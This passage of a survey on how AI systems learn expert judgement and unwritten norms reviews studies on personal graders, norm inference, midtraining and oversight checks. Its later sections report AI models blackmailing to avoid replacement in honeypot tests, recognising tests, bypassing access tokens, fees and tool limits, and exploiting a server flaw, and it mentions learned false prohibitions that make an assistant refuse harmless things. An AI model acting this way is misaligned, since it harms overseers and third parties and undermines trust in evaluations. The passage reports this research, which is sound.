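But filtering is often better than keeping everything. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with ones by their AI system, without any discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time. But the reviewers also agreed with one another only about half the time, and judgements that noisy would produce a tie even if one side's proposals were much better. The tie therefore doesn't show that the AI system matched human researchers.

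### Standards that experts can't state

If experts disagree because they weigh things differently, it may help to ask each of them to explain their criteria. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether such explanations help a model predict an expert's scores. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored patent-based business proposals on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, the need for the product, market size and competitive advantage. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for the scores they gave some example proposals.

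The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. When the model had no information about the expert, its accuracy ranged from 2% to 34% across experts. After it was fine-tuned on a few of each expert's scores, the range was 22% to 46%. Fine-tuning barely improved accuracy for the expert who started at 34%, but raised it from 9% to 46% for another.

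To test the questionnaires, Lin and colleagues used model editing, a technique designed to correct facts by making targeted changes to a network's weights. They edited the model with example scores and the expert's background, then added the stated criteria. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose by two points for one. The largest drop was from 32% to 18%. When they also added the experts' reasoning, accuracy for seven experts was still lower than with the example scores and background alone.

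Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning experts use knowledge they can't fully put into words. An investor may notice that a proposal resembles three failed companies without being able to list the similarities. If so, the investor's scores contain information that a rubric would leave out.

The experts answered the questionnaire after they had scored the proposals, so their criteria may instead be rationalisations. An expert who sincerely reports that market size matters most might have been reacting to how clearly the proposal was written. Tacit knowledge would leave the list of criteria incomplete, but an incomplete list should not make a model less accurate if the model uses it sensibly. The drops in accuracy therefore fit rationalisation slightly better, since it would make the criteria wrong.

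But the editing method may be to blame. A technique for inserting facts into a small model may work poorly with paragraphs of general advice, even accurate advice. Baig and colleagues found that showing models the researchers' scoring instructions usually improved the models' predictions, and raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60%. But those models were far more capable than the small one, and the researchers had read the instructions *before* scoring, so the criteria could shape their judgements.

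An experiment could separate these explanations. Half of the experts would write down their criteria before scoring and half afterwards. A strong model would use the criteria to predict the scores. If only the later criteria made the predictions worse, rationalisation would be the likely cause. If the earlier criteria were accurate but added little to a good set of examples, tacit knowledge would be more plausible.

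Some examples were also much more useful than others. In Lin and colleagues' tests, editing the model with a single scored proposal improved accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points, depending on the proposal. Average accuracy was highest after six examples and then fluctuated. Judgements that depended on outside knowledge were the hardest to learn, with average accuracy of 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness.

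Experts don't always agree even with themselves. Lin and colleagues had experts rescore some proposals about three months after first scoring them. The scores stayed the same in 37.5% of cases, fell by a point in 25%, and rose by a point in 37.5%. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. If the result is typical, though, a model that matches an expert's exact score 40% of the time is about as consistent with the expert's scores as the expert is, and much of its apparent failure to learn the expert's standard is noise in the scores.

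### Learning one person's taste

A developer can train a separate grader for each expert instead of looking for a shared standard. This suits differences in taste, since two reviewers who want different things can both get what they want. But one person supplies far less data than a whole field.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 comparisons. Their system first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores, $s(A)$ and $s(B)$, are the same for every researcher. Researcher $u$ is then predicted to prefer proposal A when

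$$(w + \Delta w_u)\cdot\big(s(A)-s(B)\big) + \text{rules} > 0$$

The weights $w$ represent the general taste of the field, and $\Delta w_u$ represents how the researcher's taste differs from it. The rules cover preferences that depend on context. The system adds a personal rule only if it corrects at least one earlier error and doesn't make any correct prediction wrong.

Fan and colleagues learned the general weights from the majority vote of three language models, which were given the outcome of each piece of research, including its citations. The finished system uses only what was known when the proposal was written. It has to judge a pair correctly in both orders, and pairs about which the researcher was more confident count for more.

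Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each made 15 comparisons for training and ten for testing. The full system scored 0.693, well above the 0.479 that a language model reached with the 15 comparisons in its prompt, and above the 0.642 of the best alternative method. But the general weights and rules scored 0.680 before any personal training. The test had only 70 pairs, so the gain of 0.013 from personal data amounts to about one pair. The experiment gives good evidence for starting from a shared standard, but almost no evidence that 15 comparisons can capture an individual's taste.

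Fan and colleagues also describe two researchers who judged the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five of them. Before personal training, the system didn't predict both researchers' choices correctly on any of those five pairs. Afterwards, it did on three. Correct predictions rose from four to eight out of ten for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other, for a combined 14 out of 20. A grader that made the same predictions for both researchers could get at most 15, by being right about both on the five pairs where they agreed and about one of them on each of the other five. The personal versions distinguished between the two researchers, but they also made mistakes on pairs where the researchers agreed.

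Statistics gives a rule for how far to trust personal data. Suppose researchers' true preferences vary around the group average with variance $\tau^2$, and each judgement has random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If the developer knows the group average precisely and has $m$ judgements from one person, the best estimate gives that person's data a weight of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/m}$$

and the group average the rest. If the error variance is 30 times the variance between people, 15 judgements earn a weight of one third and 2,000 earn over 98%.

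Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, did collect 2,000 ratings per person. Five language models wrote 2,000 research ideas in response to 400 real requests, and two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2. At one minute per idea, that is 33 hours of work each. Three language models also rated the ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate grader for each of the five raters, then tested which of two ideas it predicted the rater would score higher:

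| Whose ratings the grader had to predict | Grader trained on the same person | Grader trained on the other PhD researcher | Graders trained on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Personal training beat training on the other researcher by two points in one case and five in the other. Even those gaps may be slightly overstated, because Gu and colleagues used the same test requests to choose which version of each grader to keep. The graders trained on language models' ratings did much worse, though they received a literature review that the others didn't. The two researchers seem to share most of what the graders learned, and a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for either researcher's.

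Gu and colleagues then used each grader to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to propose ideas. Before an idea was graded, another model rewrote it in plain language to limit the reward for polished writing. The reward was the grader's score minus penalties for length, bad formatting and five general weaknesses, such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing an infeasible study.

The first researcher preferred the idea from the model trained for them to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second did so in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce a combined total of at least 36 out of 60 about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared their own model with the one trained for the other, so we can't tell whether the ideas suited their individual tastes or were better in general.

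The language-model raters did make that comparison, and each usually preferred the model trained on its own ratings. For one of these raters, Gu and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the reward removed. The full system won 51 of 76 comparisons against a version without the personal grader, and 69 of 76 against a version without the five general penalties. The penalties for ordinary weaknesses therefore made more difference than the personal grader, even though the method was built around individual taste.

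A personal grader also lacks the main benefit of asking many people, which is that their independent errors cancel. If a reviewer always underrates theoretical work, the assistant learns to underrate it too, and the reviewer is unlikely to notice because the advice sounds right. The grader can also go out of date. Lin and colleagues' experts changed many of their scores within three months, so a model trained on last year's ratings may reflect opinions the researcher has since dropped.

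A researcher may also like an idea that doesn't work. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the scientific impact of the ideas would require carrying out the studies. Until somebody does, a personal grader can help a researcher find attractive projects sooner, but some of those projects will fail.

Separate graders would be most useful to the foundation when it doesn't need a single answer. An author could receive one comment in the style of a reviewer who favours bold designs and another in the style of one who favours safe designs, and decide between them. But when the committee ranks proposals for funding, it has to combine the two scores. If one reviewer values discovery and the other values reliability, the committee can't determine from their ratings how much each value should count.

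## Learning norms from examples of behaviour

Organisations often settle disagreements like this with a rule. The foundation might count every reviewer's score equally, whatever that reviewer values. Such a rule is a norm, a shared standard of what a group permits, requires or forbids. An assistant that works for the foundation has to follow its norms, but most are unwritten, so the assistant may have to learn them from what people do.

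A norm differs from a preference in that one person can't waive it. A reviewer may prefer to write short comments, but an author can ask for longer ones. The author can't see a competitor's draft by asking, because confidentiality protects the competitor. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people think of norms as constraints shared by everyone in a situation, and of desires as belonging to individuals. A person can therefore want to do something but not do it because a norm forbids it.

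A learned reward blurs this difference because it gives each output a single number. If a rubric deducts 0.9 for leaking another applicant's results, a comment can offset the leak by asking about sample size (worth 0.7) and suggesting a timetable (worth 0.3). Offsetting like this is sensible for preferences, but it is a poor way to treat confidentiality.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence of a norm, because people can act alike for many reasons. Suppose no comment in the foundation's archive mentions another applicant's draft. The foundation may forbid such comments, reviewers may be in the habit of discussing one draft at a time, or each reviewer may receive only one draft, which makes comparisons inconvenient. The assistant has read every draft in the archive and could often give more useful advice by comparing an applicant's method with a rival's. It shouldn't do this if the foundation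 forbids it, but the comments would look the same under all three explanations.

### What good conduct proves

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure this evidence. Suppose ten people walk round a lawn although a shortcut crosses it. If a norm forbids the shortcut, assume that each person has a 1% chance of taking it anyway. If nothing forbids it, assume that 30% of people would take it. The ratio of the two probabilities is

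$$\frac{P(\text{all ten go round}\mid\text{norm})}{P(\text{all ten go round}\mid\text{no norm})} = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.70}\right)^{10} \approx 32$$

The ten walkers' behaviour is about 32 times as likely if the lawn has a norm as it is if the lawn has none. A learner multiplies its starting odds by this ratio. If one lawn in ten has such a norm, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and the walkers' behaviour raises them to about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%.

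Now suppose the shortcut leads through mud and only 2% of people would take it even if they were free to. The same ten walkers give a ratio of $(0.99/0.98)^{10}$, or about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. About 340 people would have to avoid the mud before the ratio reached 32 to 1. Many important norms are hard to teach by example for this reason, because they forbid things that few people would do anyway. Most office workers never blackmail a colleague, so watching them for a year would reveal little about whether blackmail is forbidden or they just don't want to do it.

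The calculation also assumes that the walkers decide independently. If they are all following the first one, or the grass is wet, ten walkers provide little more evidence than one. Curation can remove the evidence altogether. Suppose an editor keeps only recordings of people who stayed off the grass, and would have made the same selection with or without a norm. Everyone in the collection then stays off the grass in either case, so the correct ratio is 1, but a learner that doesn't account for the selection would still compute 32.

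A single violation greatly weakens the evidence for a norm. If nine people go round and one cuts across, the ratio is $(0.99/0.70)^9 \times (0.01/0.30)$, or about 0.75, which slightly favours there being no norm. Now suppose a gardener scolds the person who cut across. If gardeners scold half of the people who cut across where a norm exists and 2% where none does, the scolding multiplies the ratio by 25, raising it to about 19 to 1.

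People seem to reason roughly in this way. Tan and Ong gave 200 American participants two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who has been watching, may or may not ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on the street in front of a witness. In both, participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after they saw the violation, and more likely again if the witness objected.

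The participants also distinguished norms from desires. Even when they knew what Bailey wanted, they expected Bailey to return the tray more often if a norm required it. But they also thought a norm would make Bailey more likely to want to return it. In the littering story, a model in which norms affect both desires and actions matched people's judgements best, with a correlation of 0.93. In the tray story, that model and two simpler ones all did well, so the experiment doesn't establish how people think norms and desires are connected.

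### Hard duties and accidental prohibitions

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes an artificial learner that works this way. The learner is placed in a simulated world where agents eat apples, which stop growing back if nobody cleans the river. Three experienced agents follow five norms, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean a dirty river. The learner considers 68 possible norms and assumes that the other agents know the real ones and otherwise pursue their own interests.

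For each candidate norm, the learner uses the Boltzmann-rational model to predict what the other agents would do if the norm held, then compares this with what they actually do. Actions that go against an agent's own interests are the most informative. A selfish agent wouldn't leave ripe apples on a neighbour's land, so an agent that does is probably obeying a rule. The learner picked up most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions.

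The learner did badly on one duty, which required farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaner across the map and often failed to catch up. After 300 steps the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4, and it often inferred that the duty didn't exist. Oldenburg and Tan point out that many human obligations are also hard to fulfil but remain in force. If the foundation requires reviewers to reply within two weeks and overworked reviewers rarely manage it, an assistant that learns from the archive could infer that there is no deadline.

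The learner also made the opposite mistake. It inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody moved in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call cases like this "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The foundation's archive would contain one if the submission form rejected drafts of more than 40 pages, since no reviewer would have commented on a longer draft.

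The learner kept accepting false norms as it watched more behaviour. With all five norms in force, it had found 25% of them a quarter of the way through, and 47% of the norms it accepted were real. By the end it had found 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of these errors are harmless, because the learner often accepted several versions of one rule, such as a duty to clean the river at 30% pollution and another at 40%. Others would make an assistant refuse to do things that nobody minds.

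Obligations were also harder to pass on than prohibitions. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with new ones that had to learn from the rest, a limit on eating apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations were lost even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to one role, so a new agent had at most one other agent to learn it from, and that agent rarely had to perform it.

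### What sanctions add

Nobody in that world punishes anyone. Oldenburg and Tan note that punishment would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to comply with it. Only the evidence is essential for a machine, because developers can often build in the motive to comply.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. Their benchmark puts a model into a small simulated café, shop or post office as a newcomer among five to nine other agents. The model has errands to do, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A hidden norm governs the place. Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking it, but a red cross appears over any agent that does.

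The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by recalling customs from its training data. One might forbid a certain exit or require people to queue in a zigzag. The model has 200 steps to learn the norm and writes down what it believes the norm is. It then gets new errands, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. An attempt succeeds only if the model finishes the errands without ever breaking the norm.

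| Newcomer | Success in the same layout | Success in a new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figure is higher than a typical person's would be, because it uses the best performance on each of 25 norms. Comparing the two GPT-5.6 Sol rows is more useful, and shows that the model can follow a norm once somebody states it, so it mostly fails because it hasn't worked the norm out. Newer, stronger models may do better.

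Sanctions can distinguish a norm from a habit. To test this, Li, Zhang and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents a habit that nobody was punished for lacking. A learner that copied whatever everyone did would have mistaken the habit for a norm. GPT-5.6 Sol never named the habit as the norm, and it kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

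However, the models made poor use of other agents' experience. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this supposed rule and went unpunished. In a world where every violation is punished, one such move refutes the belief, but the model gave it up only after it was penalised for one of its own moves.

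Human participants mostly reported learning from others, or equally from others and their own mistakes. The difference between these two ways of learning matters outside a game, because an assistant that learns about confidentiality by leaking a draft learns too late to protect that draft.

Training helped only a little. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, more than training it on either task alone. The model still learned almost nothing from watching other agents.

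The easiest remedy is for the foundation to state the norms it can. For the rest, it could record which comments its editors sent back and why, since an archive of approved comments contains no sanctions. Real sanctions are less helpful than red crosses, though, because they come late, in private, and sometimes for the wrong reason. For example, a reviewer who broke an unwritten rule may find out only after they stop receiving invitations.

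### Many rules fit the same examples

A sanction shows that something was wrong, but not which rule was broken. Suppose an editor sends back a comment that mentions another applicant's unpublished results. The rule could forbid mentioning unpublished results, naming other applicants, comparing drafts, or mentioning that particular applicant because they often complain. More examples would exclude some of these rules, but never all of them.

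Any finite set of examples fits many different rules. If the examples leave out ten actions, and a rule can either permit or forbid each one, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways to classify those actions. Each way can be combined with the correct classification of every example, which gives 1,024 rules that fit all the examples but differ on the other ten actions. Similarly, many reward functions can fit one person's behaviour.

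The classic case comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You are asked for 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both functions, so if you want to go on as before, perhaps you should answer 5.

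One reply is that you were following a general instruction, such as counting out both heaps and then counting them together. But you have applied the word "count" to only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. Another reply is that you were always disposed to answer 125. The sceptic then redefines quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for you to have any disposition about. Kripke adds that people are disposed to make mistakes, so what you *would* answer doesn't settle what you *should* answer under the rule.

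Kripke's sceptic allows you perfect knowledge of your past behaviour and your own mind, and still denies that any fact in them makes it addition you meant. Calling addition the simpler hypothesis doesn't answer the sceptic, because simplicity helps to choose between possible facts when evidence is lacking, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact to find. Kripke himself called the conclusion that words have no meaning "insane and intolerable", and philosophers still disagree about how to avoid it.

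Developers don't need to settle that philosophical dispute. In practice, nearly everyone who has learned to add gives 125, because people extend examples in similar ways. A model also extends examples according to tendencies it acquired in earlier training. If developers can change those tendencies, the model should learn a different rule from the same demonstrations.

### Two lessons from the same cheese

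In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Before showing a model any demonstrations, they trained it on many machine-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They call this step midtraining because it comes between a model's original training on large amounts of text and its fine-tuning.

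Researchers wrote two specs that gave a model the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other by a fondness for American culture. The researchers gave each spec, in the form of documents, to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They then gave both copies the same fine-tuning on the same cheese preferences.

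The copy trained on documents about affordability later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples fitted both values equally well, so the difference came from the documents. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed the values less strongly.

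Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got weaker results. They also measured the effect more strictly. Documents that praise America might make a model pro-American by themselves, in which case the cheese adds nothing. To show that the documents change what the *cheese* teaches, the two have to produce more together than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the test is

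$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0$$

For Llama, this was 0.16 for America, a clear effect, and −0.04 for affordability, indistinguishable from zero. Mistral Nemo showed the reverse, with 0.20 for affordability and 0.01 for America. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six showed a clear positive effect, one a marginal effect and five none. Baines and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent. They had to reconstruct some of the data and trained each model only once, so the true effect may be somewhere between the two papers' results.

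The researchers also ran a larger experiment of their own, in which the documents worked very well at first. The task was to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares out work fairly and never mentions cost. GLM-4.5-Air read documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and was then fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When it was later given assignments where the two choices differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers before the same fine-tuning picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

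Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the assignments (164) with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter favoured. The charter model's compliance fell from 90% to 13%. They interpret this as a sign that midtraining is brittle, but a good Bayesian learner might have changed its behaviour just as much. An assignment that fits both motives has a likelihood ratio of 1, so 8,000 of them give no evidence for either motive. The 164 replacements were the only assignments that distinguished between the motives, and all of them favoured profit.

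The warning still applies in practice, because 2% of the examples in a real archive could easily be lapses, and a model can't distinguish them from the rest unless something marks them. Conversation wouldn't reveal the damage either, since the 90% model and the 13% model endorsed the charter about equally often when asked about it.

Models also follow norms less reliably when the norms appear only in the documents. Two of the charter's seven clauses never came up in the demonstrations. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two in 53% of cases when given documents describing them, compared with 19% for a copy given unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses fully, with or without the documents. Describing a norm therefore helps, but far less than giving examples of people following it.

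### Examples with reasons

AI developers care most about the norms for what a model does when misconduct would serve its goal. A common test gives the model control of a fictional company's email. The emails show that the company plans to replace the model, and that the model could prevent this, for example by blackmailing an engineer. Scenarios that give a model an incentive to misbehave in this way are called honeypots.

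Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first had a Claude model generate scenarios much like the tests for this misconduct, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Training on these lowered the average rate of misconduct across the tests from 22% to 15%, which is a small gain for so many examples that closely matched the tests.

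The researchers then gave the assistant extra instructions to think carefully about its role and be open about its reasoning while writing its responses, and deleted these instructions before training. The assistant still didn't misbehave, but it now tended to explain why, whereas before it had often just ignored the opportunity. Training on the best of these sets lowered misconduct to about 3%. The result was similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain it.

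A refusal by itself fits many rules. An assistant may refuse to carry out blackmail because blackmail is wrong, because the plan looks risky, or because it is busy with another email. An explanation makes some of these rules much less likely. Kripke's sceptic would correctly object that the model could misinterpret the explanation too, but the explanation still rules out many of the misreadings that a refusal alone allows.

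Their best training set was quite unlike the tests. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered misconduct to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts with reasons. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader, automated assessment of misconduct. Anthropic had earlier trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

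Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing it, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes the character Claude should have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. The rewriting could have improved the recommendations, tone and explanations together, so it is harder to credit the reasons alone. Isolating the effect of the reasons would require keeping each recommendation fixed and changing only its explanation.

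Li, Wichers and colleagues came closer to such a test. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules of about the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone. Reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with more rules. Some of the benefit therefore comes from saying more about the norm, whether or not the addition is a reason.

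They also used midtraining on this kind of test, with a spec that explains why a model shouldn't cling to its own survival. The demonstrations were short conversations that involved no email or other tools:

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

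Midtraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about 40 on Qwen2.5-32B. On Qwen3-32B, the factor was about 60 for demonstrations without reasoning and 10 for those with it. These reductions don't account for the 41 million tokens of documents used in midtraining.

Midtraining's advantage can disappear when there are enough demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, large sets of demonstrations with written reasoning matched midtraining, and both brought misconduct close to zero. Harder tests might reveal a difference again. If they don't, examples can teach the norm without the documents, as long as there are many of them and they include reasons. The foundation could ask reviewers to add a sentence to each comment explaining why they raised the point.

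Other evidence suggests that the benefits depend on what comes later in training. Baines and colleagues reproduced the low misconduct rate, 6%, in Qwen2.5-32B. The rate rose to 31% when 2% of the demonstrations showed the wrong conduct, and to 67% when 20% did, which is about where the model had been before any of this training. The documents still gave some protection, since a model trained without them had a rate of 65% when 2% of its demonstrations were wrong.

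OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more discouraging result. Its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories, articles and other documents about AI systems that behave well, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. Most of the documents' effect had faded by the end of this second stage. On tests of models acting as agents, the model did no better on average than one trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems, or one trained on neither set.

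Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, while OpenAI left safety out of its later training to isolate the effect of the documents. OpenAI's documents also described what AI systems did in particular scenarios rather than teaching a spec. Most likely, documents can give a model a norm, but the norm fades if nothing in later training depends on it.

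### What low misconduct rates can hide

A low score on a honeypot test is also consistent with many rules the model could have learned. It may have learned not to harm people, or only not to commit blackmail in stories about email. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a few specific scenarios and a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. During honeypot tests, the model, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation that extreme, and chose not to report them in full. Those two are also the only released models that Anthropic had trained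 on scenarios similar to the tests. One guess is that this training taught them to spot such scenarios.

Honeypots also test widely known norms. Models do not need to infer that blackmail is wrong, and in these experiments they sometimes called it unethical and did it anyway. The tests therefore measure whether a model acts on a norm it already knows. NormGym offers better evidence of whether a model can discover an office's unwritten rules, which is a separate ability.

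In later case studies, Anthropic looked for other kinds of misconduct, such as altering records, hiding a code change or coaching a human to act on the model's behalf. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes further cases from both tests and ordinary work. Claude got round restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In other cases it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

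A fee or an access token usually reflects a norm about who may see the data, but an agent could treat it as just a technical obstacle. An agent's actions alone don't show whether it missed the norm or recognised it and gave it too little weight. One way to find out is to repeat such tasks with the norm stated outright, as Li, Zhang and colleagues did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the agent stopped bypassing the restriction, it probably hadn't known the norm, but if it continued, more examples of what the norm requires would be unlikely to help.

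## Checking a learned reward when there is no right answer

Suppose the foundation has trained its assistant and wants to know whether the comments improve proposals. It has no answer key, so it has to test the training method on a task that does have one, or compare the results with a judgement it trusts more than the grader's. Each check measures something slightly different from the real goal, so the foundation has to assume that a good result on the check means the comments improve proposals.

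| Check | What a good result establishes | What the foundation must also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method on a task whose answers stay hidden during training | The method can produce real improvement | Reviewing resembles that task in the ways that matter |
| Sandwiching | Weak supervision was enough to satisfy a stronger expert | The stronger expert would notice what matters |
| Compare the grader with experts on unseen cases | The grader predicts the experts | The experts are right, and later comments resemble the test cases |
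| Ask a second judge that played no part in training | The gain isn't peculiar to one grader | The two judges make different mistakes |
| Wait for outcomes | Projects did better with the advice | The measured outcome is the one the foundation wants |

### Hidden answers and planted flaws

RARO's tests on mathematics used the answer checker only to measure the result, not in training. A developer has little reason to trust a method that fails such a test. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work where no checker exists, because a reviewer's comment is a less reliable guide to what is right than an expert's answer in mathematics, which is nearly perfect.

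Testing whether AI agents can match a hidden discovery comes closer to the foundation's problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The hidden technique makes a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. An agent could have got full credit for a quite different technique if it performed as well, whereas Jiang's scoring of research ideas credited only those that resembled later papers. The foundation could check a grader by seeing whether it ranks the hidden technique above the agents' weaker inventions. But the result would apply mainly to ideas that someone can try out quickly, and one hidden discovery is a very small sample.

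A developer who has no correct answers can still test a grader with planted errors, which Fanconi and colleagues used in training. A sound grader should prefer a comment to a copy of it with a false claim inserted. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and researchers trained a critic to point them out. After training, the critic missed far fewer planted bugs. The researchers then asked people to judge, without running the code, whether programs written by a model worked. People who had the critic's help did better on average, but the difference could have been noise. Natural flaws are evidently harder to catch than planted ones, or at least different from them. Leike would therefore also train models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible.

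### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching test, graduate students might supply the foundation's demonstrations and feedback, while senior reviewers stay out of training and judge the assistant at the end. If the senior reviewers rate the assistant as highly as one trained on their own feedback, the students' supervision was good enough. Ye and Benton's study used this design, with a stronger language model in place of the senior reviewers.

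The foundation ultimately cares about a different gap, between its senior reviewers and a perfect judge. Suppose a senior reviewer's score is $q + b$, where $q$ is quality and $b$ is a bias common to the whole field, and a student's score is $q + b + w$, where $w$ is the extra error from inexperience. A training method that removes $w$ entirely will pass the test however large $b$ is. The test therefore works best for errors that experience is known to correct, such as missing a statistical mistake.

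Time limits are an easy way to turn a strong judge into a weak one. Leike describes an experiment with school maths problems in which people had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. One model learned to write correct solutions that a small verifier model would accept, another learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people checked solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers instead trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at checking its solutions. However, the model whose solutions were easier to check solved fewer problems than it could have.

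The foundation could have reviewers judge a comment after five minutes and again after an afternoon, and count how often the verdict changes. That would reveal errors caused by haste, but not errors that a reviewer would still make after an afternoon.

### Training a judge of philosophical arguments

Comparing a grader with experts on unseen cases takes fewer resources, and it is the check developers use most often. The result depends heavily on which cases they hold back. If the foundation holds back random comments, the test contains the same drafts and reviewers as the training data, and the grader may succeed by recognising them. To learn how the grader handles a new reviewer, the foundation would have to hold back all comments from some of its reviewers.

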